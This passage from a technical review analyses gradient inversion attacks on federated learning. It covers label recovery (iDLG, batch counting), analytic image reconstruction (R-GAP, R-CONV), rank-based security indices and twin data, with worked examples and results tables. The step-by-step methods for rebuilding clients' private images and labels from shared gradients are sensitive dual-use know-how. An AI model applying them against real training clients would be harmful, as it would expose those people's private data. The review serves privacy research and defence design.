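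Other activation functions, such as tanh and leaky ReLU, can output negative numbers. With $a=(1,\,-0.4)$, the gradients for the three classes are (0.2, −0.08), (−0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.12), so each has one negative entry. All three are multiples of $a$, but the gradient for the true class, class 2, points in the opposite direction from the other two. Its dot product with the gradient for class 1 is −0.116, while the gradients for classes 1 and 3 have a dot product of about +0.07. The general iDLG rule is therefore to pick the class whose gradient has a zero or negative dot product with every other class's gradient.

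This general rule can't identify the label when there are only two classes, because their gradients are exact opposites and either class could be the true one. The attacker then needs a bias or non-negative activations. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) applies the $p-y$ formula to a language model that sorts texts into two classes. It adds up the weight gradients for each class and treats the total as $p-y$ times the sum of the absolute activations. That is correct only if no activation is negative, which is not generally true of language models. If the activations add up to a negative number, the method mistakes each class for the other.

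The formula also shows why DLG fails when it settles on a wrong label. If the dummy label assigns all its probability to a wrong class, the dummy derivative for the true class is positive, and no change to the image can make it match the client's negative derivative. On an untrained network with 100 classes, the bias of the true class alone adds about 0.98 to the gradient distance. An attacker could spot many of these failures because the distance stalls well above zero.

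### What the attacker gains

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on LeNet, a small convolutional network, over 1,000 runs, each starting from random weights. Each search used L-BFGS for 300 iterations. They shrank the LFW faces to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the share of runs that found the right label.

| Dataset | Classes | DLG | iDLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 89.9% | 100% |
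| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.3% | 100% |
| LFW | 5,749 | 79.1% | 100% |

The DLG column gives the failure rate that the original paper omits, although for a smaller network than ResNet-56. The iDLG column mostly confirms that the code implements the algebra correctly.

After reading the label, iDLG runs the same search as DLG with the label fixed. Zhao and colleagues plotted the share of runs whose mean squared error fell below various thresholds. iDLG did better than DLG on all three datasets, especially LFW. The gain may be largest on LFW because its labels are so long. DLG has to find 8,821 unknowns, 5,749 of them in the label, while iDLG has to find only the 3,072 pixel values. In the one example they show, a face, iDLG needed about 90 iterations to match DLG's result after 200.

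Attackers now routinely recover the labels before the images, according to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, a survey by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025). The survey assumes the labels are known when it evaluates attacks on images. Chen and Vikalo (2024) call that assumption unrealistic in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*.

The rule has rare exceptions, although Zhao and colleagues say it holds for any network at any stage of training. In *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Liang and He (2024) found that iDLG recovered 100% of labels on CIFAR-100, 99.9% on ImageNet and only 95.6% on Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs. They traced the errors to untrained networks that happened to give one wrong class a probability of practically 1. Only two classes then have a nonzero gradient, and the two are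 exact opposites, as in the two-class case. If the network is certain and correct, the whole gradient is zero. Wang, Liang and He then use the network's own prediction as the label, but a real attacker couldn't compute that prediction without the image.

### Soft labels

Engineers often train with soft labels, which spread the 1 over several classes. Label smoothing turns (0, 1, 0) into something like (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to keep the network from becoming overconfident. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, producing a label such as (0.6, 0.4, 0).

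The derivative is still $p_i-y_i$, but its sign no longer reliably identifies the classes in the label. If a network outputs (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) for an image with the smoothed label above, the derivatives are (−0.07, 0.15, −0.08), and only the true class has a positive one. If a network outputs (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for the mixup label, the derivatives are (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3), and only one of the two mixed classes has a negative one.

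If the last layer has biases, dividing the weight gradient for a class by its bias gradient gives the activations $a$. The attacker runs these through the last layer to get the probabilities, then subtracts the bias gradient from the probabilities to get the label.

Wang, Liang and He worked out what to do without biases. The weight gradient $g_r$ for any class $r$ is still a multiple of $a$, so the attacker is missing only one number, the scale $\lambda$. Each guess at $\lambda$ yields a complete label:

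$$\hat{y}_i(\lambda)=\mathrm{softmax}(W\lambda g_r)_i-\frac{\rho_i}{\lambda}$$

Here $W$ holds the last layer's weights and $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the gradient for class $i$ to the gradient for class $r$. At $\lambda=1/(p_r-y_r)$ the formula returns the true label.

Many wrong values of $\lambda$ also give a plausible label. The entries always add up to 1, and in one example from Wang, Liang and He, every $\lambda$ from −2.00 to −1.33 also made them all positive. The attacker therefore has to know what kind of soft label the client used. With smoothing, all entries except the largest should be equal, and with mixup, all except the largest two. They search for the $\lambda$ that makes those remaining entries most nearly equal. On ResNet-50, this recovered at least 97.6% of the labels on each of three datasets. Their worst result was 88.3%, for mixup on an untrained AlexNet.

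They also measured how a wrong label affects the image, using mixup on CIFAR-10 with an untrained LeNet. The images reached a PSNR of 28.2 dB with the recovered label, almost the same as with the true one. DLG's joint search reached 24.3 dB, and iDLG's hard label only 10.7 dB. So if the client uses soft labels, iDLG can do far worse than DLG, the method it was meant to improve. But when they compared gradients by angle instead of squared distance, the joint search reached 26.5 dB, slightly better than the 25.8 dB from fixing the true label.

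### Labels in a batch

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule needs a separate gradient for each example. In a batch of $B$ examples, of which $m_n$ belong to class $n$, averaging gives:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b_n}=\bar{p}_n-\frac{m_n}{B}$$

where $\bar{p}_n$ is the average probability that the network gives class $n$ over the batch. Take an untrained network with three classes that gives each a probability of one third, and a batch of four images, three from class 2 and one from class 3. The bias gradients are about (0.33, −0.42, 0.08). The sign reveals class 2 but misses class 3.

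With 1,000 classes and a small batch, $\bar{p}_n$ is usually tiny, so the gradient for a class in the batch tends to stay negative. *See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) used this in GradInversion, an attack on batches of ImageNet photographs. Adding up the weight gradients for each class and looking for negative totals found 95.9% of the labels in batches of 8, but only 80.5% in batches of 96. GradInversion instead takes the most negative entry for each class, which can be negative even when the total is positive, and guesses the $B$ classes with the lowest values. This raised accuracy to 99.6% for batches of 8 and 97.9% for batches of 96.

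Yin and colleagues assumed that no label appears twice in a batch and tested only batches without repeats. They say this generally holds when a batch is much smaller than the number of classes. But in random draws from 1,000 equally common classes, labels repeat in about 3% of batches of 8, about two-thirds of batches of 48, and about 99% of batches of 96. Repeats are even more common when a client's photos are mostly of a few things.

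### When labels repeat

Once labels can repeat, the attacker has to count them. Rearranging the formula for the bias gives the count:

$$m_n=B\left(\bar{p}_n-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b_n}\right)$$

In the example above, this gives the correct counts of 0, 3 and 1. The attacker needs only the counts, because the order of the images in a batch doesn't affect the gradient. But $\bar{p}_n$ depends on the private images, so the attacker has to estimate it. The estimate must be within $1/(2B)$ of the true value for the count to round correctly, which is 0.125 for a batch of 4 and about 0.002 for a batch of 256. Untrained networks are the easiest to attack because they tend to give every image similar probabilities.

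Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, estimated the probabilities by running dummy data through the network. They used the weight gradients, so they also had to estimate the average size of the activations. In batches of 16 where one label appeared nine times, GradInversion's rule got 49.4% of the labels right, because it can list each class only once. Geng and colleagues report 94% to 100% for their method on batches of up to 256, but their table contains an error. The rows for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with every label appearing four times are identical. At four images per label, a batch of 256 would need 64 different labels, and CIFAR-10 has only 10.

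Chen and Vikalo got weaker results from an upgraded version of this method, which scored 66.6% on batches of 256 with an untrained ResNet-50. They also tested an upgraded version of the attack in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (2021), which uses the size of the gradients as well as their sign and assumes non-negative activations. On LeNet, its accuracy was 98.4% with ReLU and 6.3% with tanh.

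*Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023) solves a system of linear equations for the class counts, and works on batches of up to 4,096 images, even when some activations are negative. Chen and Vikalo also solve for all the counts together, but they account for how the network confuses classes. Their server runs a small labelled dataset through the current model and records how much probability the model assigns to every other class for images of each class. It then looks for the mix of labels that best explains the bias update. On untrained networks, this recovered at least 99.6% of the labels after one pass over the client's data and at least 90% after ten. Label recovery fell to about 80% once the model classified 80% of images correctly, because a well-trained model's gradients are small, so errors in the estimates matter more.

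A single wrong label can ruin the recovered images. In tests by Geng and colleagues on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, their attack and GradInversion both scored about 20 dB when no labels repeated. With one repeat, GradInversion necessarily got a label wrong and dropped to 10.6 dB, while their attack scored 19.1 dB. Even with correct labels, their attack's score fell to 13.6 dB when every label appeared twice, and images of the same class came back partly fused. Guo and colleagues attribute this to images of the same class having similar gradients.

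Some recent attacks avoid counting by testing every class. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* recovers one example at a time and subtracts its contribution from the gradient, which requires knowing that example's label. The attacker tries each class and keeps the one for which the subtraction leaves no remainder at the neurons where that example appears alone, so repeated labels elsewhere in the batch don't interfere. *No More Guessing* (2026) also tests each class, but its server first alters the weights of the classification layer, which an honest-but-curious server would not do.

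Zhang and Chow (2024) show in *GDBR* that an earlier layer's gradient still leaks a client's labels if the client encrypts only the last layer's gradient. Their attacker estimates the typical activations and probabilities from public or random data, then works forward from the unencrypted gradient to $p-y$. The attack works mainly in the first round, while the server still knows the last layer's weights. In their convolutional networks, they also replaced the final pooling layer with a convolution.

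Mixing several clients' updates is a bigger obstacle. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested label counting on a model trained on sketches, with an attacker who saw only the clients' combined update after a round of federated averaging. With one client, the attacker got seven of eight labels right. With more than five, the estimate was worse than assuming equal numbers of every class. The attacker had worked out each class's typical gradient from public sketches. The model classified most of these correctly, so their gradients were small, whereas a few confidently misclassified sketches dominated the private update.

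## Why a gradient can determine an image

DLG accepts any input that reproduces the shared gradient. If only one input does, it must be the private image, but if several do, the attacker can't tell which is real. The number of inputs that fit depends on the network, its weights and the private example, not on the optimiser. But a search can also fail when only one input fits, because L-BFGS doesn't find it. Both failures leave the attacker with a bad picture, so they are easy to confuse. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, point out that most researchers who saw attacks fail assumed that the gradient held too little information, when the search might have been the cause.

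### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

For one kind of layer, simple algebra settles the matter. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. Output $j$ is $z_j=W_jx+b_j$, where $W_j$ is row $j$ of the weights. Raising the bias slightly raises $z_j$ by the same amount, while raising a weight raises $z_j$ by that amount times the input it multiplies. The chain rule then gives:

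$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W_j}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_j}\,x^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b_j}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x^\top=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W_j}\Big/\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b_j}$$

The division cancels the unknown factor and leaves the input. In the earlier one-layer example, dividing $(0.45,\,0.18)$ by 0.9 gives $(0.5,\,0.2)$. The attacker doesn't need the label, the weights or any knowledge of the later layers. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) used this kind of leak to argue that an earlier system for joint training exposed data to an honest-but-curious server.

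Any row of the layer with a nonzero bias gradient yields a copy of $x$, so the attacker needs only one such row. With ReLU, many rows have a bias gradient of zero. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* explains that an inactive ReLU has a slope of zero, so the row's weight and bias gradients are both zero and their ratio is undefined.

Geiping and colleagues extended the result to whole networks. Their Proposition 3.1 covers networks that have a biased fully connected layer preceded only by fully connected layers, which need not have biases. If the derivative of the loss with respect to each of these layers' outputs has at least one nonzero entry, the gradient uniquely determines the network's input.

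The proof is a recipe that works backwards from the biased layer. Take the private input $x=(0.5,\,0.2)$ again, and a first layer with weight rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$, ReLU activations and no bias. Its outputs are 0.9 and 0.8. A second layer with weights $(1,-1)$ and a bias of 0 turns these into 0.1. If the target is 0.6 and the loss is half the squared error, the error is −0.5, and the client sends:

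- $(-0.45,\,-0.40)$ for the second layer's weights and −0.5 for its bias;
- $(-0.25,\,-0.10)$ and $(0.25,\,0.10)$ for the two rows of the first layer.

The attacker divides $(-0.45,\,-0.40)$ by −0.5 and gets $(0.9,\,0.8)$, the outputs of the first layer. Both are positive, so both ReLUs have a slope of 1. Multiplying −0.5 by the second layer's weights gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker uses these in place of the missing bias gradients. Dividing the first row of the first layer's weight gradient, $(-0.25,\,-0.10)$, by −0.5 gives the input, $(0.5,\,0.2)$.

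The nonzero condition rules out a network that already fits the example perfectly. If the target had been 0.1, the error and the whole gradient would have been zero, as for every other example the network fits perfectly. Geiping and colleagues note that no attacker could tell such inputs apart, although ordinary training rarely drives an image's gradient to exactly zero.

Most image classifiers have a fully connected layer at the end rather than the start, so the ratio gives only the activations entering that layer, as it did in the recovery of soft labels. An attacker would still have to work back through the convolutional layers to recover the image. With a batch, the ratio gives only a mixture of the examples, with coefficients that add up to 1, as Bouros and Liavas (2026) show in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*. Separating the examples exactly requires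 extra conditions, such as the sparse activations that the attack in *SPEAR++* (2025) exploits.

### The same example without a bias

Without the bias, the output of the one-layer example is $w\cdot x$, with $w=(1,2)$. The private input is still $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and the target is 0, so the error is 0.9. The client now sends only the weight gradient, $0.9\times(0.5,\,0.2)=(0.45,\,0.18)$.

Suppose the attacker knows that the target is 0. The input $(-0.5,\,-0.2)$ has an output and an error of −0.9, so its gradient is also $-0.9\times(-0.5,\,-0.2)=(0.45,\,0.18)$. The gradient is always a multiple of the input, so any matching input must be $t\,(0.5,\,0.2)$ for some number $t$. Its error is $0.9\,t$ and its gradient is $t^2\,(0.45,\,0.18)$, which matches only if $t$ is 1 or −1. These two equations in two unknowns have two solutions because they aren't linear. The attacker can pick the right one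 because pixel values can't be negative.

If the target is unknown, the pixel range doesn't help. The attacker can choose any nonzero error $r'$ and fit the gradient with:

$$x'=\frac{(0.45,\,0.18)}{r'},\qquad y'=\frac{0.81}{r'}-r'$$

An error of 0.9 gives the private example. An error of 1.8 gives the input $(0.25,\,0.1)$ with target −1.35, and an error of 0.45 gives $(1,\,0.4)$ with target 1.35. All three have a gradient distance of zero. The inputs that fit form a line through the origin, excluding the origin itself, and every error of 0.45 or more puts the input inside the pixel range. As images, these would all be the same picture at different brightness, so the attacker would still learn what it showed.

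The factor $\lambda$ that was missing when an attacker tried to read soft labels without biases is the same ambiguity.

### Why convolutions leave fewer equations

Because a convolutional layer reuses its filter at every position, the gradient for each weight is a sum over all of them. Eltaras, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *R-CONV*, work through a 3 by 3 image and a 2 by 2 filter. The filter fits in four positions and produces four outputs. If $\delta_1$ to $\delta_4$ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to these outputs, and the pixels run row by row from $x_1$ to $x_9$, the gradient for the filter's top-left weight is:

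$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_1}=\delta_1x_1+\delta_2x_2+\delta_3x_4+\delta_4x_5$$

The other three weights give similar sums, so there are four equations for nine pixels. A fully connected layer with nine inputs and four outputs would have 36 weights, and each derivative would contain a single pixel. Dividing by the bias gradient no longer isolates a pixel either, because the bias gradient of a filter is $\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3+\delta_4$ and the ratio is a mixture of four different pixels. In effect, the four patches of the image act as a batch of four small examples.

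Each additional filter adds four equations with its own values of $\delta$. Three filters give twelve equations, enough to solve for nine pixels if the attacker knows the $\delta$ values.

### Counting constraints

Zhu and Blaschko used such equations to build R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy). It starts at the last layer and recovers the input to each layer in turn by solving a linear system, so it needs no search. At layer $i$, the unknowns are the $|x_i|$ values of the layer's input.

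The sums above are the *gradient constraints*. Each of the layer's $|W_i|$ weights gives one constraint, and the attacker knows the coefficients from the layers already solved.

*Weight constraints* come from the forward pass. The attacker has already recovered the input to the next layer, and inverts the activation function to get $z_i$, the outputs of layer $i$ before activation. The weights are public, so each of the $|z_i|$ outputs gives a linear equation in $x_i$. A ReLU output of zero gives no equation, because any negative number could have produced it.

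The $|\mathcal V_i|$ *virtual constraints* come from earlier layers. If the first layer turns 3,072 pixel values into 5,400 outputs, those outputs must satisfy 2,328 further equations, which help the attacker recover the outputs at the second layer. With most activation functions these equations are nonlinear, so R-GAP can't use them. DLG satisfies them automatically because it passes every dummy image through the first layer.

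The rank analysis index subtracts all of these from the number of unknowns:

$$\mathrm{RA}_i=|x_i|-|W_i|-|z_i|-|\mathcal V_i|$$

$$|\mathcal V_i|\approx\sum_{n<i}\Big[\max(|z_n|-|x_n|,0)-\max(|x_n|-|z_n|-|W_n|,0)\Big]$$

The second term inside the sum subtracts whatever an earlier layer left undetermined. A network's index is the highest value among its layers. A positive index means full recovery is impossible, and a negative one means it is possible if the equations are independent. For the 3 by 3 image, one filter gives $9-4-4=1$ and two filters give $9-8-8=-7$.

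If the first layer has a positive index, the gradient alone cannot determine the image. There are then fewer equations than pixels, so an attacker could add some pattern to the image without changing the first layer's outputs or gradient. Later layers receive the image only through those outputs, so the rest of the gradient stays the same too. Only the limits on pixel values restrict how much of the pattern can be present.

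This is also why architecture matters more than the number of parameters. Every extra weight adds a term to the gradient distance, but the gradients for weights in the later layers all depend on the same first-layer outputs and the label, so even a million more of them can't restore detail that the first layer has discarded. Geiping and colleagues likewise say that having more parameters than pixels isn't enough.

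The index also shows why a network without strides helped DLG. A stride of 2 leaves only about a quarter of the output positions, and therefore about a quarter of the weight constraints.

### Testing the index

Zhu and Blaschko ran DLG on five small networks with CIFAR-10 images, which are the same size as those in CIFAR-100:

| Where constraints are short | Index | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −484 | 0.0000000042 |
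| Near the image | 405 | 0.056 |
| Near the image | 405 | 0.063 |
| Intermediate layer, but virtual constraints fill the gap | −208 | 0.00027 |
| Intermediate layer, and virtual constraints don't fill the gap | 316 | 0.013 |

The two networks with an index of 405 had many more weights than the one at −484, yet their reconstructions were more than ten million times worse. The index puts the networks in the right order, and those with negative values gave copies that Zhu and Blaschko could barely distinguish from the originals. However, the test was small, with only five networks, all built to illustrate the point. The errors of the two networks that allow full recovery also differ by a factor of about 64,000, so the error depends on more than whether full recovery is possible.

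Better evidence for virtual constraints comes from Zhu and Blaschko's comparison of DLG and R-GAP on a six-layer network called CNN6. They gave DLG the true labels. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error was 0.010 for R-GAP and 0.050 for DLG. They then cut the second convolutional layer to 20 channels, which left that layer with too few constraints unless the virtual ones are counted. R-GAP's error rose to 1.4, while DLG's rose only to 0.053, as expected if DLG uses equations that R-GAP does not use. The index does not show which activation function makes the search easier, and on LeNet, switching from sigmoid to Leaky ReLU made DLG perform much worse.

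The index can also help in designing a defence. ResNets have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output and so carry information around a narrow layer. When Zhu and Blaschko cut the skip connection of the third block in a trained ResNet-18, the index rose and the error of Geiping and colleagues' attack nearly tripled. Cutting the eighth block's connection left the index and the error about the same. Neither change reduced the network's accuracy.

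The same experiment on ResNet-101 shows that an attack can do badly even when there are plenty of constraints. The index was about −14,000, so the constraints were plentiful, but the attack's error was 0.96, far worse than anything in the table. Cutting one skip connection raised the error to 1.3 and cutting another raised it to 1.8, most likely because the search became harder. The number of constraints can't explain the increase, since the index didn't change. Zhu and Blaschko describe the index as an upper bound on the risk, not a prediction for any one image.

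### When equations repeat each other

Counting equations overstates what an attacker knows if some of them follow from others. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, therefore use the rank of each layer's linear system, which is the number of independent equations. Two of their networks have a single convolutional layer with six filters, followed by a fully connected layer:

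| Filter and stride | Outputs | Rank shortfall | R-GAP MSE | DLG MSE | Hybrid MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, stride 1 | 5,400 | 0 | 0.0000 | 2.0 | 0.0008 |
| 4 by 4, stride 2 | 1,350 | 1,470 | 0.035 | 215,000,000 | 0.005 |

The layer with stride 2 has 1,350 outputs and 288 weights, which give 1,638 constraints on 3,072 pixel values. The shortfall is 1,470 rather than 3,072 − 1,638 = 1,434, because 36 of the constraints are redundant, one for each ordered pair of the six filters, including a filter paired with itself. For each pair, multiplying the first filter's gradient constraints by the second filter's weights and summing gives the same equation as multiplying the second filter's outputs by the first filter's $\delta$ values and summing.

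When the rank is too low, the linear system has many solutions. R-GAP returns the one with the smallest overall pixel values, but there is no particular reason for that one to be the private image. Chen and Campbell's hybrid method starts from that solution and uses gradient matching with a total-variation penalty to choose a better one. This cut the error on the second network from 0.035 to 0.005, but the penalty favors smooth images, a preference that doesn't come from the gradient.

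The first row of the table is the clearest case of a failed search. The gradient determines the image, and R-GAP recovered it almost perfectly, but DLG didn't find it. These results are averages over only two images, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Chen and Campbell also propose a security score for a network with $d$ convolutional layers, where $n_i$ is the number of inputs to layer $i$:

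$$c=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{d-i+1}{d}\,\big(\mathrm{rank}_i-n_i\big)$$

A score of 0 means that no layer is short of equations. Lower scores mean more security, and shortfalls in layers near the image count most. The score leaves out virtual constraints, which Chen and Campbell think become redundant if the attacker solves all the layers jointly. They also found that adding these constraints to the objective barely improved the reconstructed images.

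The score is calculated one layer at a time, so its omission of virtual constraints matters. The network with the lowest score of the eight, −6,211, should have been the most secure, but the hybrid method's error on it was 0.014, the fourth lowest, and DLG had its best result there. The network's second layer is short by 9,316 equations. However, the first layer expands 3,072 pixel values into 12,544 outputs, which creates 9,472 virtual constraints, enough to make up the difference. Zhu and Blaschko's index for the second layer is slightly negative, which fits the results better.

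### Getting through ReLU

R-GAP depends heavily on weight constraints, and ReLU destroys many of them. R-CONV, an attack by Eltaras and colleagues, avoids this problem. It needs only the slope of the activation function, not the layer's outputs before activation. For ReLU, the attacker can tell the slope from whether the next layer's input is positive or zero. For sigmoid, the slope is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the activation. The attacker carries the derivatives back through these slopes to obtain the $\delta$ values, then solves only the gradient constraints. This doesn't work for functions such as GELU and Swish, whose slope can't be determined from their output.

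R-CONV had an average MSE of 0.00000022 and took about 6 seconds per image on a LeNet with fewer filters than the original. DLG had an error of 0.093 and took a minute on the ordinary LeNet. These averages cover only the images in one figure. The paper's PSNR of 115 dB for R-CONV is also misleading because it evidently combines an error on the 0-to-1 scale with a maximum pixel value of 255. On a consistent scale, the PSNR would be about 67 dB, which still indicates an excellent copy.

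Eltaras and colleagues argue that Zhu and Blaschko underestimate gradient constraints. They disagree less than this suggests, because Zhu and Blaschko were comparing gradient and weight constraints in the layers nearest the image, which have many outputs and few weights. Deeper in the network, the proportions reverse. The follow-up paper, *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, calculates the number of filters that gradient constraints require by dividing the area of the layer's input by the area of the filter. A 4 by 4 input with 3 by 3 filters needs only two. With 5 by 5 filters, a 32 by 32 image needs 41 and a 224 by 224 photograph would need about 2,000. For the early layers of large images, the follow-up attack therefore goes back to weight constraints and activation functions that it can invert, so it has no way around ReLU in those layers.

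### Twin data

Even with enough equations, there can be a second solution, such as $-x$ in the example without a bias. Zhu and Blaschko call an input that produces exactly the same gradient as the real one *twin data*, and they found a family of such inputs in binary classification.

Their label $y$ is −1 or 1. Multiplying the network's output by the label gives the margin $\mu$, which is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\mu})$, and its slope with respect to the margin is $-1/(1+e^{\mu})$. Suppose the network has ReLU or Leaky ReLU activations and no biases. Multiplying the image by a positive number $t$ then multiplies every activation and the margin by $t$ as well. Each weight's gradient is an activation times a factor that is proportional to the slope of the loss, so the scaled image has the same gradient as the original when:

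$$\frac{t}{1+e^{t\mu}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\mu}}$$

One solution is always $t=1$. For an image with a margin of 3, another is $t\approx0.114$, so a copy of that image at about 11% of its brightness produces the same gradient for every weight in the network, no matter how many weights there are.

The quantity $\mu/(1+e^{\mu})$ rises until the margin is about 1.28, then falls towards zero. An image with a larger margin therefore has a dimmer twin, an image with a margin between 0 and 1.28 has a brighter one, and a misclassified image has no twin. Zhu and Blaschko describe the twin as smaller than the real data, which is true only for margins above 1.28. Margins in an untrained network tend to be close to zero, and an image with a margin of 0.1 has a twin about 45 times as bright, far outside the pixel range. As training raises the margins, the twin moves into the range where DLG might find it.

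When Zhu and Blaschko started DLG near a twin, it converged to the twin instead of the real image. They think this partly explains why random starting points work badly on trained networks. Recovering the twin still breaches privacy because an attacker can brighten it, although this also brightens any noise left by the search.

An image and a scaled copy of it can share the same gradient only in some settings. Biases rule this out because they don't scale with the image. With three or more classes and a known label, the single scale factor $t$ would have to satisfy several equations at once, which it generally can't.

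### A proof for two-layer networks

The counting arguments cover a single image and leave open whether the equations are independent. Wang, Lee and Lei proved recovery for a whole batch under explicit assumptions. Their network has $m$ hidden units and no biases:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

Each $w_j$ is a list of independent Gaussian numbers, and every $a_j$ is $1/m$. The loss is the squared error. Leaving out constant factors, the gradient for $a_j$ over a batch of $B$ examples with errors $r_i$ is:

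$$g_j=\sum_{i=1}^{B}r_i\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i)$$

In a wide network, the errors hardly depend on any single $w_j$. The gradient is then a list of $m$ measurements of one function, $g(w)=\sum_i r_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i)$, taken at $m$ random points that the attacker knows. The function's third derivatives contain products of three pixel values from the same image. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, allows the attacker to estimate the average of these derivatives from the measurements alone, by multiplying each $g_j$ by a fixed polynomial in $w_j$ and averaging. The result is a three-dimensional table of numbers:

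$$T\approx\sum_{i=1}^{B}r_i\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'''(w\cdot x_i)]\;x_i\otimes x_i\otimes x_i$$

The entry at position $(a,b,c)$ of the table $x\otimes x\otimes x$ is $x_ax_bx_c$. If the images are linearly independent, a sum of $B$ such tables can be split into $B$ tables of this form in only one way, and each table determines one image. For ReLU, whose third derivative averages to zero, the attacker uses the fourth derivative.

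The theorem assumes that the inputs have length 1 and are linearly independent, that the labels are −1 or 1, and that $B$ is at most about $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limit is about 7 images for CIFAR and 20 for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The width $m$ has to grow in proportion to $d$. The average error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$, so recovery is approximate for any finite network, and halving the error takes four times as many hidden units.

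The method fails if the third and fourth derivatives of the activation function are zero, as they are for linear and quadratic activations. No other method could work in these two cases either. With a linear activation, the whole gradient depends on the images only through the sum $\sum_i r_ix_i$, and many different batches have the same sum. With a quadratic activation, the gradient depends on the images only through $\sum_i r_i\,x_ix_i^\top$, a table of products of two pixel values. For example, if the errors are equal, the images $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the same table as $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0.71,\,-0.71)$, apart from rounding, because rotating both vectors together doesn't change it. Products of three pixel values do change under this rotation, so the attacker needs a nonzero third derivative.

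Ordinary activation functions such as ReLU, tanh and sigmoid pass this test. But the proof assumes that all the output weights have the same value. Engineers don't normally set them that way, and an honest-but-curious server can't choose them. In the main construction for deeper networks, the server sets most of the weights by hand so that the early layers pass the input through unchanged, which makes it an active attack. Wang, Lee and Lei also sketch a version with random weights in every layer. Most of their experiments use artificial data, such as two inputs that each have a single nonzero entry, with 5,000 hidden units.

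They conclude that when gradient matching fails, the search is more likely to be the cause than a lack of information. This is well supported for wide, shallow, untrained networks, but a convolutional network with a positive index is a counterexample to the general claim. An earlier theorem they cite implies that matching a gradient is NP-complete even for one example, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A unique answer may therefore exist but be impractical to find.

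### What a gradient distance of zero proves

A distance of zero proves that the dummy is one of the inputs that produce the observed gradient. If the first layer is fully connected, has a bias and has at least one nonzero bias gradient, the dummy's input is the private image, which the attacker could have computed by division without a search. If the first layer is convolutional and has too few constraints, the dummy may contain an arbitrary amount of some pattern that doesn't affect the gradient. With a negative index, a unique solution is plausible but not certain, because some equations can be redundant and other isolated inputs can produce the same gradient.

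Real searches stop at a small gradient distance rather than at zero, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even in the one-layer example with a bias, which has a unique solution, a distance of 0.0001 can correspond to a combined error in the input and target of about 0.003 or about 0.034, depending on the direction of the error. In a deep network the range may be far wider. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* attributes the slow progress of attacks to this problem. It argues that as models get deeper and batches larger, many candidate inputs yield similar gradients, and no optimiser can choose among them. This is an interpretation of failed attacks, not a proof, but it is compatible with the theorem of Wang, Lee and Lei, because two images can have different gradients that are too close for a search in ordinary computer arithmetic to separate.

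## Which networks, weights and starting points let the search converge

Zhu and colleagues wrote that their attack "can happen anytime during the training", but they only ran it on networks with random weights. When researchers tried it on other networks, it often failed. The outcome depended on training, the choice of random weights, the activation function and the first dummy image. In several of these cases another method got a much better image from the same gradient, so the search caused those failures.

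### Trained and untrained networks

Geiping and colleagues tested DLG's combination of Euclidean distance and L-BFGS on the first 100 images of the CIFAR-10 validation set. They attacked the small, smooth LeNet from the DLG code and a more realistic ResNet, each before and after training, and assumed the labels were known. Because the search often fails from a bad starting point, they allowed 16 restarts on LeNet and 8 on the slower ResNet. The table gives the average PSNR and its standard deviation.

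| Network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth LeNet | 46.25 ± 12.66 dB | 13.24 ± 5.44 dB |
| ResNet | 10.29 ± 5.38 dB | 6.90 ± 2.80 dB |

The typical error is about one brightness level out of 255 at a PSNR of 46.25 dB, and about 56 levels at 13.24 dB. The trained ResNet's 6.90 dB is barely above 6 dB, the lowest score a plain mid-grey image can get.

Unlucky starting points can't explain the drop on LeNet. If one start in ten had worked on the trained network, 16 restarts would have produced a good copy of about four images in five, and the average would have been much higher. Missing information can't fully explain the drop either, because Geiping and colleagues' own attack, which compares gradients by angle and uses Adam, scored 18.08 dB on the trained LeNet and 13.95 dB on the trained ResNet.

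The ResNet results are less certain. Geiping and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0001 for L-BFGS, compared with 1 in the original. Even on a simple bowl-shaped function, steps that short would cover less than half the distance to the answer in 300 iterations. The value may be a misprint, because it is hard to reconcile with the 46 dB result on LeNet. If it is correct, the ResNet searches may have stopped long before they could succeed.

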